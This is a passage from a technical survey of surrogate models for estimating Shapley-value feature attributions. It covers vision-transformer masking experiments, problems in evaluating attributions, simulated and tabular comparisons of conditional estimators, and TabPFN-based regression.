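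Even a perfect surrogate's divergence would rise in this test as more patches are hidden, because less information remains. As shown earlier, the average divergence is the sum of an unavoidable part and a fitting error. The unavoidable part is the same for all seven variants when the same number of patches is missing, so the gaps between them reflect how well each approximates the conditional expectation. The surrogates have an advantage because they were trained to minimise this divergence, but the accuracy results suggest that the improvement extends beyond this measure.

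Zeroed pixels probably work well after fine-tuning because they always produce the same patch. Covert and colleagues describe this as equivalent to a fixed mask token, and training can adjust the attention layers to give it little weight. X-rays have large black areas where zero might also be a real pixel value, but confusing hidden patches with real black ones there does little harm, since a hidden patch from a black area was probably black anyway.

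In this experiment, training on incomplete images mattered more than how missing patches were encoded. If the software doesn't support attention masks, zeroed pixels are a reasonable substitute, provided the surrogate trains on them. The same substitution doesn't work for tables of binary features, because a zero could be either a real value or a missing one, and training can't resolve that ambiguity. Dropping the missing patches' tokens can still save computation, because self-attention on half the patches involves about a quarter as many pairs.

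The test also covers only random deletions, which scatter the gaps and usually leave parts of the object visible. Deleting patches in order of importance tends to remove the whole object first. Random training subsets rarely contain a gap of that shape, so the surrogate has to extrapolate.

### Whether a transformer needs the fine-tuning

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in an earlier paper, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs for a ResNet-50 and dropped the same patches' tokens for a small vision transformer. The ResNet's predictions shifted towards classes such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton, apparently because of the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image missing, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the image. The transformer usually kept its prediction or changed to a related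 class. It did worse when patches were blacked out than when their tokens were dropped, so the way patches are removed does matter for a network that hasn't been trained on images with missing patches.

Jain and colleagues then retrained both networks with half of the patches removed. The ResNet became much more stable, but the transformer behaved about the same as before. They concluded that transformers don't need retraining if the missing tokens are dropped.

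The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Jain and colleagues counted how often the predicted class changed. If the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.95 to 0.55 in a two-class problem, the prediction stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.41. Shapley values are averages of differences between such probabilities, so the KL divergence is more relevant to a surrogate. The measure can't be the whole explanation, because Covert and colleagues also found a difference in accuracy. Another possible reason is that Jain and colleagues always removed half the patches during retraining, so their transformer wasn't retrained on nearly empty images, where fine-tuning helped most in Covert and colleagues' study.

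Recent work on medical images also suggests that attention masks alone aren't enough. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a transformer that detects a brain tumour in a scan but switches to "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant regions and leave the tumour visible. They measure this bias by the KL divergence between the predicted class frequencies on incomplete and complete images. On one of their three image datasets, it was 0.170 for the unchanged transformer and 0.150 with attention masks. With fine-tuning on incomplete images, it was below 0.03 on all three.

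Sridhar and colleagues propose *MCal*, a correction that requires less computation because it adjusts only the network's output and leaves the network unchanged. If z is the vector of raw class scores for an incomplete image, the corrected scores are Wz + b. They fit the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected scores predict the class that f assigns to the complete image. With ten classes, this takes only 110 parameters. They recommend a separate correction for each share of missing patches, and on the dataset above this reduced the bias to 0.0088.

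MCal resembles a very small subset surrogate, but it doesn't estimate the conditional expectation. Its training target is the class that f chose, without the probability, so a scan with a 60 per cent chance of a tumour counts as a certain tumour. Using f's probabilities as the target would fix this without making the best W and b harder to find. More fundamentally, the correction receives only the class scores, so two incomplete scans with the same scores get the same corrected prediction, even if only one still shows a tumour.

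The bias measure is also unsuitable for judging surrogates. Suppose 60 per cent of scans show a tumour, f is accurate, and every patch is missing. The correct value v(∅) is about 0.6 for every scan, so a perfect surrogate always predicts "tumour" as the most likely class. Its measured bias is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51, although its output is correct. Because the measure depends only on which class is most likely, a surrogate can also have zero bias while its individual predictions are wrong.

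Covert and colleagues suggest language models for future work. In text classification, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a method closer to FF-SHAP. It trains a network based on the language model BERT to reproduce precomputed Shapley values under squared error, without a subset surrogate. The network therefore learns any distortion caused by how those values handle missing words.

### Scoring attributions with the surrogate behind them

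Covert and colleagues trained an explainer network on the surrogate's outputs with FastSHAP's loss and named the method *ViT Shapley*. They compared it with other methods on 1,000 images per dataset. The *insertion* and *deletion* tests work like the inclusion and exclusion scores in the FastSHAP experiments, but they average the fine-tuned surrogate's probability for the true class instead of the evaluator's accuracy. A higher score is better for insertion and a lower score is better for deletion.

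| Method | Imagenette insertion | Imagenette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

RISE averages predictions over 2,000 random masks, LRP traces the prediction back through the layers, and leave-one-out removes one patch at a time. ViT Shapley scored best in all four tests, with the largest margins on deletion. On the pet photographs, it clearly led on deletion and was level with RISE on insertion (0.945 against 0.946).

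These tests are circular because the surrogate g that defined the attributions also scored them. If g's output wrongly depends on a background patch, the explainer learns to rank that patch highly. Deleting the patch then lowers g's output, so the mistake improves the deletion score.

The insertion and deletion tests can detect errors made by the explainer, as a comparison with Kernel SHAP shows. Covert and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP on the same surrogate until its estimates converged, which took between 30 minutes and two hours per image. On 100 images, Kernel SHAP's deletion score was 0.589, well below ViT Shapley's 0.691, and its insertion score was slightly higher. Attributions closer to the surrogate's exact Shapley values therefore scored better on both tests. The tests can't reveal errors in the surrogate, because those errors affect both the attributions and the scoring.

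ViT Shapley's explainer has considerable error, as its attributions for the true class correlated at nearly 0.8 with the converged Shapley values. However, it takes only 10 milliseconds per image, whereas standard Kernel SHAP needed about 120,000 runs of the surrogate to become as accurate.

A third measure, *faithfulness*, is more directly circular. It correlates the sum of the removed patches' attributions with the resulting drop in probability, over subsets of all sizes, and the explainer's loss already trains the attributions to add up to changes in g's output. Yet ViT Shapley scored only 0.711 for the true class on Imagenette, while RISE, LRP and three gradient methods scored between 0.700 and 0.705. For the other classes, ViT Shapley scored 0.672, but those five methods scored about −0.68. This is probably because they give most patches positive attributions, so the sum mainly reflects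 how many patches are missing. Removing more patches lowers the probability of the true class and raises the others, which would explain the change of sign. Their high scores for the true class are therefore weak evidence that they found the right patches.

The tests also put RISE and leave-one-out at a disadvantage because both methods calculate attributions by setting pixels to zero, while the surrogate used for scoring was trained with masked attention. In the FastSHAP experiments, replacing zero-filled inputs with a surrogate improved Kernel SHAP considerably, and it might also help RISE.

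### A classifier trained with masking from the start

In one additional experiment, Covert and colleagues avoided part of the problem by training an Imagenette classifier with random attention masks from the beginning. The classifier could then handle incomplete images without a separate surrogate, which could introduce errors. Its own output for the visible patches serves as v(S), so the test measures how removing patches changes the output of the model that the attributions are meant to explain.

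| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.988 | 0.736 |
| RISE | 0.982 | 0.793 |
| LRP | 0.972 | 0.806 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.977 | 0.881 |
| Random order | 0.957 | 0.957 |

ViT Shapley still came first, so its lead doesn't depend on an error in a surrogate. But its margin over RISE on deletion was 0.057, compared with 0.169 in the main experiment. Leave-one-out also improved, while LRP and ViT Shapley got worse. This would make sense if a classifier that wasn't trained with missing patches had made the methods that delete patches perform worse, although the two classifiers may differ in other ways.

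This experiment can't show how well a surrogate represents a classifier trained only on complete images. A classifier trained with masks also learns a different quantity, the true class probability given the visible patches, as explained earlier for training on labels.

### Separate evaluators and retraining

Covert and colleagues also checked their results by removing between 1 and 182 of the highest-ranked patches from Imagenette images and recording how quickly accuracy fell. A good explanation should make it fall fast. They again used the surrogate to measure accuracy, then repeated the test with a separate evaluator model, trained on the true labels with random masks as in EVAL-X. ViT Shapley produced the fastest decline with both models. It also produced the fastest rise in accuracy when they inserted the most important patches first.

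The third version followed ROAR, which removes the patches that an explanation method ranks as most important and trains a new classifier on the resulting images. ViT Shapley was still the best method for insertion, but several other methods beat it on deletion because the retrained classifier stayed more accurate without ViT Shapley's top patches than without theirs.

That result could mean that ViT Shapley missed important patches, but the retrained classifier may also use the position and shape of the gaps. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two sources of information:

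$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

Here C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the image after filling the gaps. The left-hand side is the information x′ contains about the class, which limits how accurate the retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information x′ adds once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask alone. The third term can offset the second, but it is zero if the mask can be recovered from x′, as it can when a reserved colour marks the gaps.

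In Rong and colleagues' example, the task is to decide whether an object is in the left or right half of an image. A good explanation leads the test to remove the half with the object. The retrained classifier can then find the answer from the position of the gap and reach perfect accuracy, so the test would rate the explanation as useless. In the formula, the mask supplies the full bit of information about the class and the other two terms are zero.

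The leak also occurs in real data. Rong and colleagues tested popular attribution methods and found that the masks revealed a significant amount of information about the class. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives evidence of the same problem without retraining. It compares black or grey filling with *layer masking*, which suppresses the hidden region inside the network. When a mask covered the object itself, black or grey filling reduced accuracy much less than layer masking did on classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks.

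ViT Shapley may be especially vulnerable to this leak. Covert and colleagues chose which patches to remove by explaining each image's true class, in both the training and test sets. Because ViT Shapley ranks patches differently for each class, the choice of patches can depend directly on the label. The attention-based methods use the same ranking for every class, so their choice of patches can't leak the label in this way.

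To reduce the spatial leakage, Covert and colleagues retrained the classifier again, this time without position embeddings. The transformer then treats the patches as an unordered collection. It can still use the number of missing patches, but that number is the same for every image at a given stage of the test. With this classifier, ViT Shapley produced the fastest drop in accuracy, but only when few patches were missing. This supports their view that spatial leakage at least partly caused the earlier result. The evidence is limited because removing the position embeddings also prevents the classifier from using the arrangement of the visible patches. ViT Shapley showed the same advantage with a small transformer, again only without position embeddings.

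The checks are good evidence that ViT Shapley's lead doesn't come only from reproducing one surrogate's mistakes. A separately trained evaluator wouldn't share all of those mistakes, and the classifier trained with masks didn't need a surrogate. The checks do less to rule out that the tests favour one definition of importance, because the surrogate and the separate evaluator both learn what the visible patches reveal about the class, including through associations that f may not use.

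For instance, ViT Shapley often highlights the face of a man holding a tench, a kind of fish. Covert and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier f relies on such background features. But if men's faces often appear in photographs of tench, a conditional surrogate raises the probability of "tench" when only the face is visible, even if faces don't affect f's output. An explanation that highlights the face would then score better under both the surrogate and the separate evaluator. Replacing the face with other plausible content and running f on the edited photograph would test more directly whether f relies on the face.

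## Surrogates in statistics: tests against known conditional expectations

The image experiments judged attributions with a surrogate or another trained evaluator, because nobody knows the true conditional expectations for photographs. Statisticians can know them for small tables by simulating the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) used simulated data to compare the subset surrogate with five other kinds of estimator. A separate regression for each subset was usually more accurate than one surrogate for all subsets.

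| Class | How it estimates v(S) | Methods in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Marginal removal | Random training rows |
| Empirical | Takes the missing values from training rows that resemble the input on S | Weights based on distance |
| Parametric | Assumes a family of distributions and draws the missing values from it | Gaussian, Gaussian copula, generalised hyperbolic, Burr |
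| Generative | Learns the distribution of the missing values | Conditional inference trees, VAEAC |
| Separate regression | Fits one regression to the outputs of f for each subset | Five types of regression |
| Surrogate regression | Fits one regression to the outputs of f for all subsets | The same five types and two neural networks |

The Gaussian copula keeps each feature's own distribution and uses a Gaussian model only for the dependence between features. VAEAC is a variational autoencoder that can fill in any pattern of missing features.

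### How the surrogate encodes a subset

The surrogate receives the feature values, with zeros in place of the missing ones, followed by one mask bit per feature. Here a mask bit is 1 when the feature is missing. This reverses the convention used so far but doesn't change what a model can learn. For example, a patient aged 60 with a blood pressure of 140 and a weight of 80 kilograms becomes (60, 0, 80, 0, 1, 0) when blood pressure is missing.

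The training table contains the masked copies of each row described earlier. Because the masking happens in the table, any regression method can act as a surrogate. Olsen and colleagues used five:

- a linear model
- a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one smooth curve per feature
- projection pursuit regression (PPR), which adds up smooth curves of weighted sums of features
- a random forest
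- CatBoost, which adds up many small decision trees

The two neural networks are trained on randomly drawn masks instead of the whole enlarged table. One copies the surrogate of Frye and colleagues, which samples subsets with Shapley weights and marks missing inputs with an out-of-range value (here −5) instead of mask bits. The other, designed by Olsen and colleagues, sets missing inputs to zero and adds mask bits. Its subsets are drawn by coin toss, and it is trained on each subset together with its complement. The networks also differ in depth, width and other details, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to the mask bits alone.

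### Simulated data with a known answer

The simulated tables have eight normally distributed features. The correlation between features i and j is $\rho^{|i-j|}$, with ρ set to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. For such data, the missing features given the visible ones also follow a normal distribution, with a known mean and covariance:

$$\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}$$

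Here μ is the vector of feature means and Σ is the covariance matrix. The subscripts S and $\bar S$ mark the visible and missing features. To find the true v(S) as precisely as needed, one draws enough completions from this distribution, say 10,000, and averages f over them. The Shapley formula then turns the 256 values of v into true Shapley values, and each method's score is its mean absolute error against these values on 250 test inputs.

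The outcome functions range from a linear function to a sum of cosines with interaction terms such as $x_1x_2+x_1x_2^2+x_2x_1^2$. For each one, Olsen and colleagues generated 1,000 noisy outcomes and fitted a model of the same form. This fitted model is f, so the true Shapley values describe its predictions, including any errors.

When the features were correlated, the parametric methods were the most accurate in almost every setting, which is unsurprising because they assume a normal distribution and the data had one. The generative methods usually came second at low and moderate correlations. At ρ = 0.9, separate regressions were more accurate than the generative methods, with PPR the best choice for the functions with interactions. The surrogates were often among the less accurate methods, and marginal removal was often the worst at high correlations. Among the surrogates, the network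 with mask bits was generally the best and beat the copy of Frye and colleagues' network in most settings. On the most complex functions, however, a random forest surrogate was at least as accurate as both networks.

The ranking stayed nearly the same with 100 or 5,000 training rows instead of 1,000. It changed more when the features followed a Burr distribution, which is skewed and produces more extreme values. The Burr method then replaced the Gaussian method in first place, and VAEAC generally came second. A parametric method's advantage therefore depends on assuming roughly the right distribution, which is hard to know for real data.

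Olsen and colleagues tuned most of the regression methods by cross-validation but left the parametric and generative methods at their default settings, which gave the regression methods an advantage in these tests.

### Why separate regressions usually win

Even in the simplest case, fitting a single model is difficult because the correct coefficient of a feature depends on which other features are visible. Suppose f is $x_1+x_2+x_3$, and the three features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. If only $x_1$ is visible, the expected value of each missing feature is $0.5x_1$, so v(S) is $2x_1$. If $x_2$ is visible too, the expected value of $x_3$ is $(x_1+x_2)/3$, and the coefficient of $x_1$ falls to 4/3. With all three visible, it is 1.

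Separate linear regressions can learn a different coefficient for $x_1$ in each subset, but a linear surrogate has only one for all of them. Its mask bits can shift the output up or down but can't change that coefficient. If the features are independent, the correct coefficient is 1 for every subset, so one coefficient is enough. This fits the simulations, where the linear surrogate was among the best methods for a linear f at ρ = 0 and among the worst at higher correlations.

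The same pattern appears on real data. For each type of regression, the table compares fitting a separate model for each subset with fitting one model for all subsets. The scores are squared errors against the output of f on test data, averaged over all subsets except the empty and complete ones. They include the unavoidable variance from hiding features.

| Regression | Abalone, separate | Abalone, surrogate | Wine, separate | Wine, surrogate |
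|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.684 | 2.912 | 0.146 | 0.162 |
| GAM | 1.298 | 2.611 | 0.124 | 0.145 |
| PPR | 1.169 | 1.548 | 0.129 | 0.149 |
| CatBoost | 1.190 | 1.298 | 0.082 | 0.108 |
| Random forest | 1.239 | 1.281 | 0.071 | 0.085 |

The study made twenty such comparisons, using five types of regression on four tables. The surrogate had the larger error in nineteen and tied in one. On the Abalone data, its disadvantage was smallest for the tree-based models, probably because a tree can split on a mask bit and then apply different rules on each side. The additive model can't do this and did worst. Adding products of inputs to the linear surrogate lets the mask bits change its coefficients, and this cut its Abalone error from 2.912 to 1.775. A surrogate must therefore be flexible enough to behave differently for different subsets, even when f is simple.

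### Where the neural surrogate catches up

A neural network has this flexibility. The next table shows the main results for five tasks, with the number of features in brackets. The two Abalone models predict a shellfish's age, and the Diabetes model predicts disease progression. The Wine model predicts a quality score, and the Adult model predicts the probability that someone earns more than $50,000.

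| Method | Abalone (7) | Abalone (8) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Adult (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate PPR | 1.169 | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate CatBoost | 1.190 | 1.213 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
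| Neural surrogate, out-of-range code | 1.244 | 1.320 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
| Neural surrogate, mask bits | 1.169 | 1.192 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

The neural surrogate with mask bits tied for first place on the smaller Abalone table and came close to first on the larger one. Abalone's features are strongly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.89, and f is a smooth PPR model. The surrogate did much worse than the best methods on Wine and Adult, where f is a random forest and a CatBoost model, respectively.

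The best separate regression generally had the same form as f: PPR for the Abalone models, random forests for Wine and CatBoost for Adult. Olsen and colleagues found the same tendency in the simulations, but the differences were small. A likely reason is that v(S) resembles f when only a few features are missing, so when f is tree-based, v(S) has many of the same jumps, which a neural network smooths out.

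On Adult, the surrogate's error was 0.019 higher than that of separate CatBoost models. The unavoidable variance cancels when we subtract one score from the other, as in the discussion of Frye and colleagues' results, so the surrogate's values were off from the conditional expectation by a root mean square of at least about 14 percentage points. The test set had only 162 people, however. Marginal removal was closer to the conditional expectation than either neural surrogate, even though it isn't designed to estimate it.

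Training explains much of this gap. The mask-bit network scored 0.045 after 500 passes through the Adult data, 0.065 when allowed 2,500 and 0.037 when allowed 10,000. Its best score, 0.030, came from starting ten networks, keeping the most promising one and training it until its validation error stopped improving. That is close to the best methods. On the smaller Abalone table, ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights and validation rows averaged 1.178, and the best scored 1.167. An analyst who trains a single surrogate can't tell from its training curve whether it is one of the good ones, so it is worth comparing several on fresh data.

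The scores are also biased towards the network with mask bits over the copy of Frye and colleagues' surrogate. They weight all subsets equally, as the mask-bit network's coin-toss training does, whereas the copy was trained with Shapley weights. The simulations don't have this bias because they measure errors in the Shapley values themselves, and the mask-bit network usually did better there too.

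Frye and colleagues' surrogate had beaten their autoencoder on every dataset. VAEAC, which extends their approach, beat both neural surrogates on four of the five tasks, so the surrogate's earlier advantage doesn't hold for all generative models.

### Running times

The surrogate moves most of the computation from explaining to training. Olsen and colleagues report processor times for explaining 250 predictions of a model with eight features and interactions:

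| Method | Training | Explaining 250 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 37 minutes |
| VAEAC | 56 seconds | 38 minutes |
| Separate PPR | 1.7 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| Separate random forests | 59 minutes | 5 seconds |
| CatBoost surrogate | 39 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Neural surrogate, out-of-range code | 14 hours | 1.8 seconds |
| Neural surrogate, mask bits | 7.5 hours | 1.9 seconds |

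The Gaussian method and VAEAC are slow here because they run f on 250 completions of each subset, almost 16 million runs in total. These runs take 35 minutes with the GAM used as f but would take about three seconds with a linear f, so the surrogate saves much less time when f is fast.

At these speeds, the mask-bit network takes less total time than the Gaussian method only after about 3,000 explanations. Most of its training time goes into trying nine combinations of settings. Using default settings would cut training time to about 50 minutes and the threshold to about 340 explanations, with some loss of accuracy. But separate PPR models trained in under two minutes and were more accurate in most of the simulations, so there is little reason to prefer the neural surrogate with eight features.

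This changes as the number of features grows. The Adult dataset has fourteen features, which require 16,382 separate regressions. Those took 35 days of processor time with CatBoost and 98 days with random forests. Surrogates trained on the fully enlarged table ran out of memory, because the table grew from 30,000 rows to 491 million. Of the surrogates, only the two neural ones, which sample their masks, could still run. The version with ten starting networks took a day and a half.

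### Advice on which method to use

Olsen and colleagues offer guidance rather than fixed rules:

| Situation | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Features are almost independent | Marginal removal |
| Distribution is known, at least approximately | A parametric method; the copula is the more robust choice |
| Distribution is unknown | A generative model or separate regressions of the same form as f |
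| Several models of the same data | A parametric or generative method, because its samples can be reused |
| f is slow, or users need explanations immediately | Separate regressions or a surrogate |
| Too many features for separate regressions | A surrogate or VAEAC |

The last recommendation is the least tested. None of the tables had more than 14 features, and Olsen and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as the number of features grows. The surrogate is most useful for problems too large for these comparisons, so the results can't show how accurate it is there. They do show that a surrogate can accept any subset of features and still be inaccurate for some.

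### Getting the two endpoints right

In these experiments, Olsen and colleagues use f(x) for the complete input, v(D), and an average over the training data for the empty one, v(∅), instead of the surrogate's outputs. This avoids the problem described for FastSHAP, whose attributions can divide up a prediction that f did not make.

The Shapley formula spreads errors in v(D) and v(∅) equally across the d attributions, with weights of 1/d and −1/d respectively. In the earlier two-feature example, if g returns 0.85 instead of 0.9 for the complete input (1,1), both Shapley values fall by 0.025, from 0.23 and 0.19 to 0.205 and 0.165. Overestimating any other v(S) raises the attributions of the features in S and lowers the others by the same total, and underestimating it does the reverse. These errors leave the sum of the attributions unchanged, so the sum cannot be used to check the surrogate's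 accuracy on partial inputs.

The Shapley kernel makes it easy to neglect the complete and empty subsets. In Kernel SHAP's regression, the kernel gives both infinite weight, which amounts to requiring an exact fit. Software often substitutes a very large number, such as a million. A probability distribution can't include infinite weights, so FastSHAP's surrogate, which trains on subsets drawn from this kernel, never trains on either one.

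The simplest remedy is to take the endpoints from f, as Olsen and colleagues do, which guarantees the correct sum. Another is to train g on the endpoints, which also helps when the analyst wants to use g by itself. The vision-transformer surrogate was trained this way, with every subset size drawn equally often. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, go further and reserve two thirds of the training data for the endpoints.

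They make three copies of every row:

1. The complete input, with f(x) as the target.
2. A fully masked input, with the average of f as the target.
3. An input whose features are masked by coin toss, with f(x) as the target.

The network trains on all three with squared error. With nine features, coin tosses alone would produce a complete input only once in 512 draws on average. If f is a neural network, g can have the same architecture and start from the weights of f, so it begins with the correct output for complete inputs.

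### A mask value with the average prediction

Richman and Wüthrich replace missing numerical features with the values from a real row m, instead of using mask bits. They choose m from the rows whose prediction is within 0.1 per cent of the average prediction, taking the one closest to the origin after standardisation. A completely masked input is identical to m, but the two need almost the same output. For a categorical feature, they add a "missing" category.

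This choice trained better than a remote mask value of 2 for every standardised feature. It removes the conflict between the empty and complete subsets, but not the ambiguity of partly masked inputs. The two-feature model gives an extreme example. Its average output is 0.48, and the input with the closest prediction is (1,0), where f is 0.5. If we use (1,0) as the mask row and train on the three kinds of copies, the best possible network gives these values for the input (1,1):

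| | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.23 and 0.19 |
| Network with mask row (1,0) | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0 and 0.39 |

The endpoints are nearly right, and the attributions add up to 0.39, close to the correct 0.42. But the first feature gets an attribution of zero because its value equals its mask value, as also happens with zero filling. In the insurance data that Richman and Wüthrich use, drivers' ages are whole numbers, so every driver whose age matches the one in the mask row would get an attribution of zero for age, a problem that mask bits would prevent.

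### Results on motor insurance

The data describe 678,007 French motor insurance policies, and f is a neural network that predicts how often a driver will make a claim. Richman and Wüthrich checked the endpoints by comparing how well f and the surrogate predicted actual claims. The figures are Poisson deviances, a measure of prediction error for counts, multiplied by 100:

| | Training data | Test data |
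|---|---|---|
| Average claim frequency, no features | 25.213 | 25.445 |
| Surrogate, fully masked | 25.213 | 25.446 |
| Original model f | 23.777 | 23.849 |
| Surrogate, complete inputs | 23.802 | 23.847 |

On complete inputs, the surrogate g predicted new claims as well as f but fitted the training data slightly less closely. Richman and Wüthrich suggest that f was slightly overfitted and that random masking regularised g. The surrogate is therefore a good predictor but not an exact copy of f. Two models can have the same average error and still disagree about many drivers, so g(x) still has to be compared with f(x) for individual drivers.

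The dataset is large enough to check the surrogate on some partial inputs too. To estimate v(S) when only a driver's age is visible, one can average f over all drivers of that age. The surrogate's curve was close to these averages. A *partial dependence plot*, which uses marginal removal for the same purpose, differed considerably from them for young drivers.

The difference comes from a French insurance rule. A driver's premium depends on their *bonus-malus* level, which starts at 100 per cent and falls by 5 per cent for each year without an accident, so reaching the minimum of 50 per cent takes at least ten years. Marginal removal can combine an age of 20 with a level of 50 per cent, which is impossible, so f has to extrapolate. For one 20-year-old, the marginal version gave the bonus-malus level a large attribution and the conditional version did not, but the two gave similar attributions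 for another driver whose age and level were outside the impossible range.

One surrogate can also supply the values for other measures of importance. When Richman and Wüthrich removed one feature at a time, the test error rose by 4.50 per cent without the bonus-malus level, but by only 0.04 per cent without population density. Without the area code, it fell by 0.01 per cent. Density and area code are almost interchangeable, so the model can use one when the other is missing, a problem Covert and colleagues warned about in their survey. When features were added one at a time, whichever of the two came first reduced the error more than the vehicle's power or fuel type did. Shapley values for the prediction error, which average over all orders of adding the features, gave density and area code similar credit. Calculating them for 1,000 policies took about a minute on a laptop.

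### Regression without training

Separate regressions are accurate but require training one model per subset. TabPFN, the pre-trained network from the first section, removes the need for this training. To estimate v(S), Olsen and Christensen give it a table of examples with only the columns in S, and the outputs of f as the outcomes. They change the columns for each new subset.

They also tried TabPFN as a single surrogate, in three ways. The direct version receives the complete table as examples and has to predict rows with missing features. The augmented version also has missing features in its examples. Since TabPFN accepts only about 50,000 example rows, each subset gets about 200 of them with eight features but only three with fourteen. The last version therefore uses a separate set of examples for each subset size. The table shows results for TabPFN 2.5, averaging eight runs on slightly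 altered inputs:

| Method | Abalone (8) | Diabetes | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 1.180 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| TabPFN, separate for each subset | 1.144 | 0.125 | 0.145 | 0.029 |
| TabPFN surrogate, by subset size | 1.175 | 0.155 | 0.148 | not run |
| TabPFN surrogate, direct | 7.277 | 0.449 | 0.245 | 0.088 |

When applied separately to each subset, TabPFN beat all earlier methods on both Abalone tables and matched the best of them on Diabetes. On the larger Abalone table, TabPFN took about four minutes on a GPU, while VAEAC took almost 12 hours on a CPU. In simulations like those described above, TabPFN was the best regression method, but the parametric methods still did better.

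Olsen and Christensen's description of TabPFN as only slightly worse than tree-based regressions when f is not smooth fits the results on Adult but not on Wine. On Wine, TabPFN's error was twice that of separate random forests and equal to that of marginal removal. A version with additional training on real datasets did a little better, with an error of 0.129. The advice to match the regression to the form of f therefore still applies.

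The direct surrogate did worse than marginal removal on three of the four tables. Olsen and Christensen think TabPFN's synthetic training data contained few tables with entire columns missing. Including masked rows among the examples helped considerably, which agrees with the image experiments, where training on incomplete inputs made the largest difference. Olsen and Christensen suggest fine-tuning TabPFN once on tables with missing columns, after which it could serve as a surrogate for many models.

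For now, a TabPFN surrogate is no faster than using TabPFN separately for each subset. TabPFN doesn't need retraining for each subset, so the surrogate saves no training time, and the masked copies slow every prediction. On the smaller Abalone table, the surrogate with examples for each subset size took 64 minutes, while using TabPFN separately took two minutes.

TabPFN also has to process its examples again for each subset, so it never produces an explanation as fast as a trained surrogate does. On Adult, with one run per prediction instead of eight, explaining predictions for 162 people took about 11 hours, or 2.4 seconds per subset, and the error stayed at 0.029. At that rate, a table of the same size with 20 features would take about a month. A trained surrogate is still more practical for larger inputs and for applications that need explanations continuously. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) uses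 the same kind of network to estimate feature importance without any access to f.
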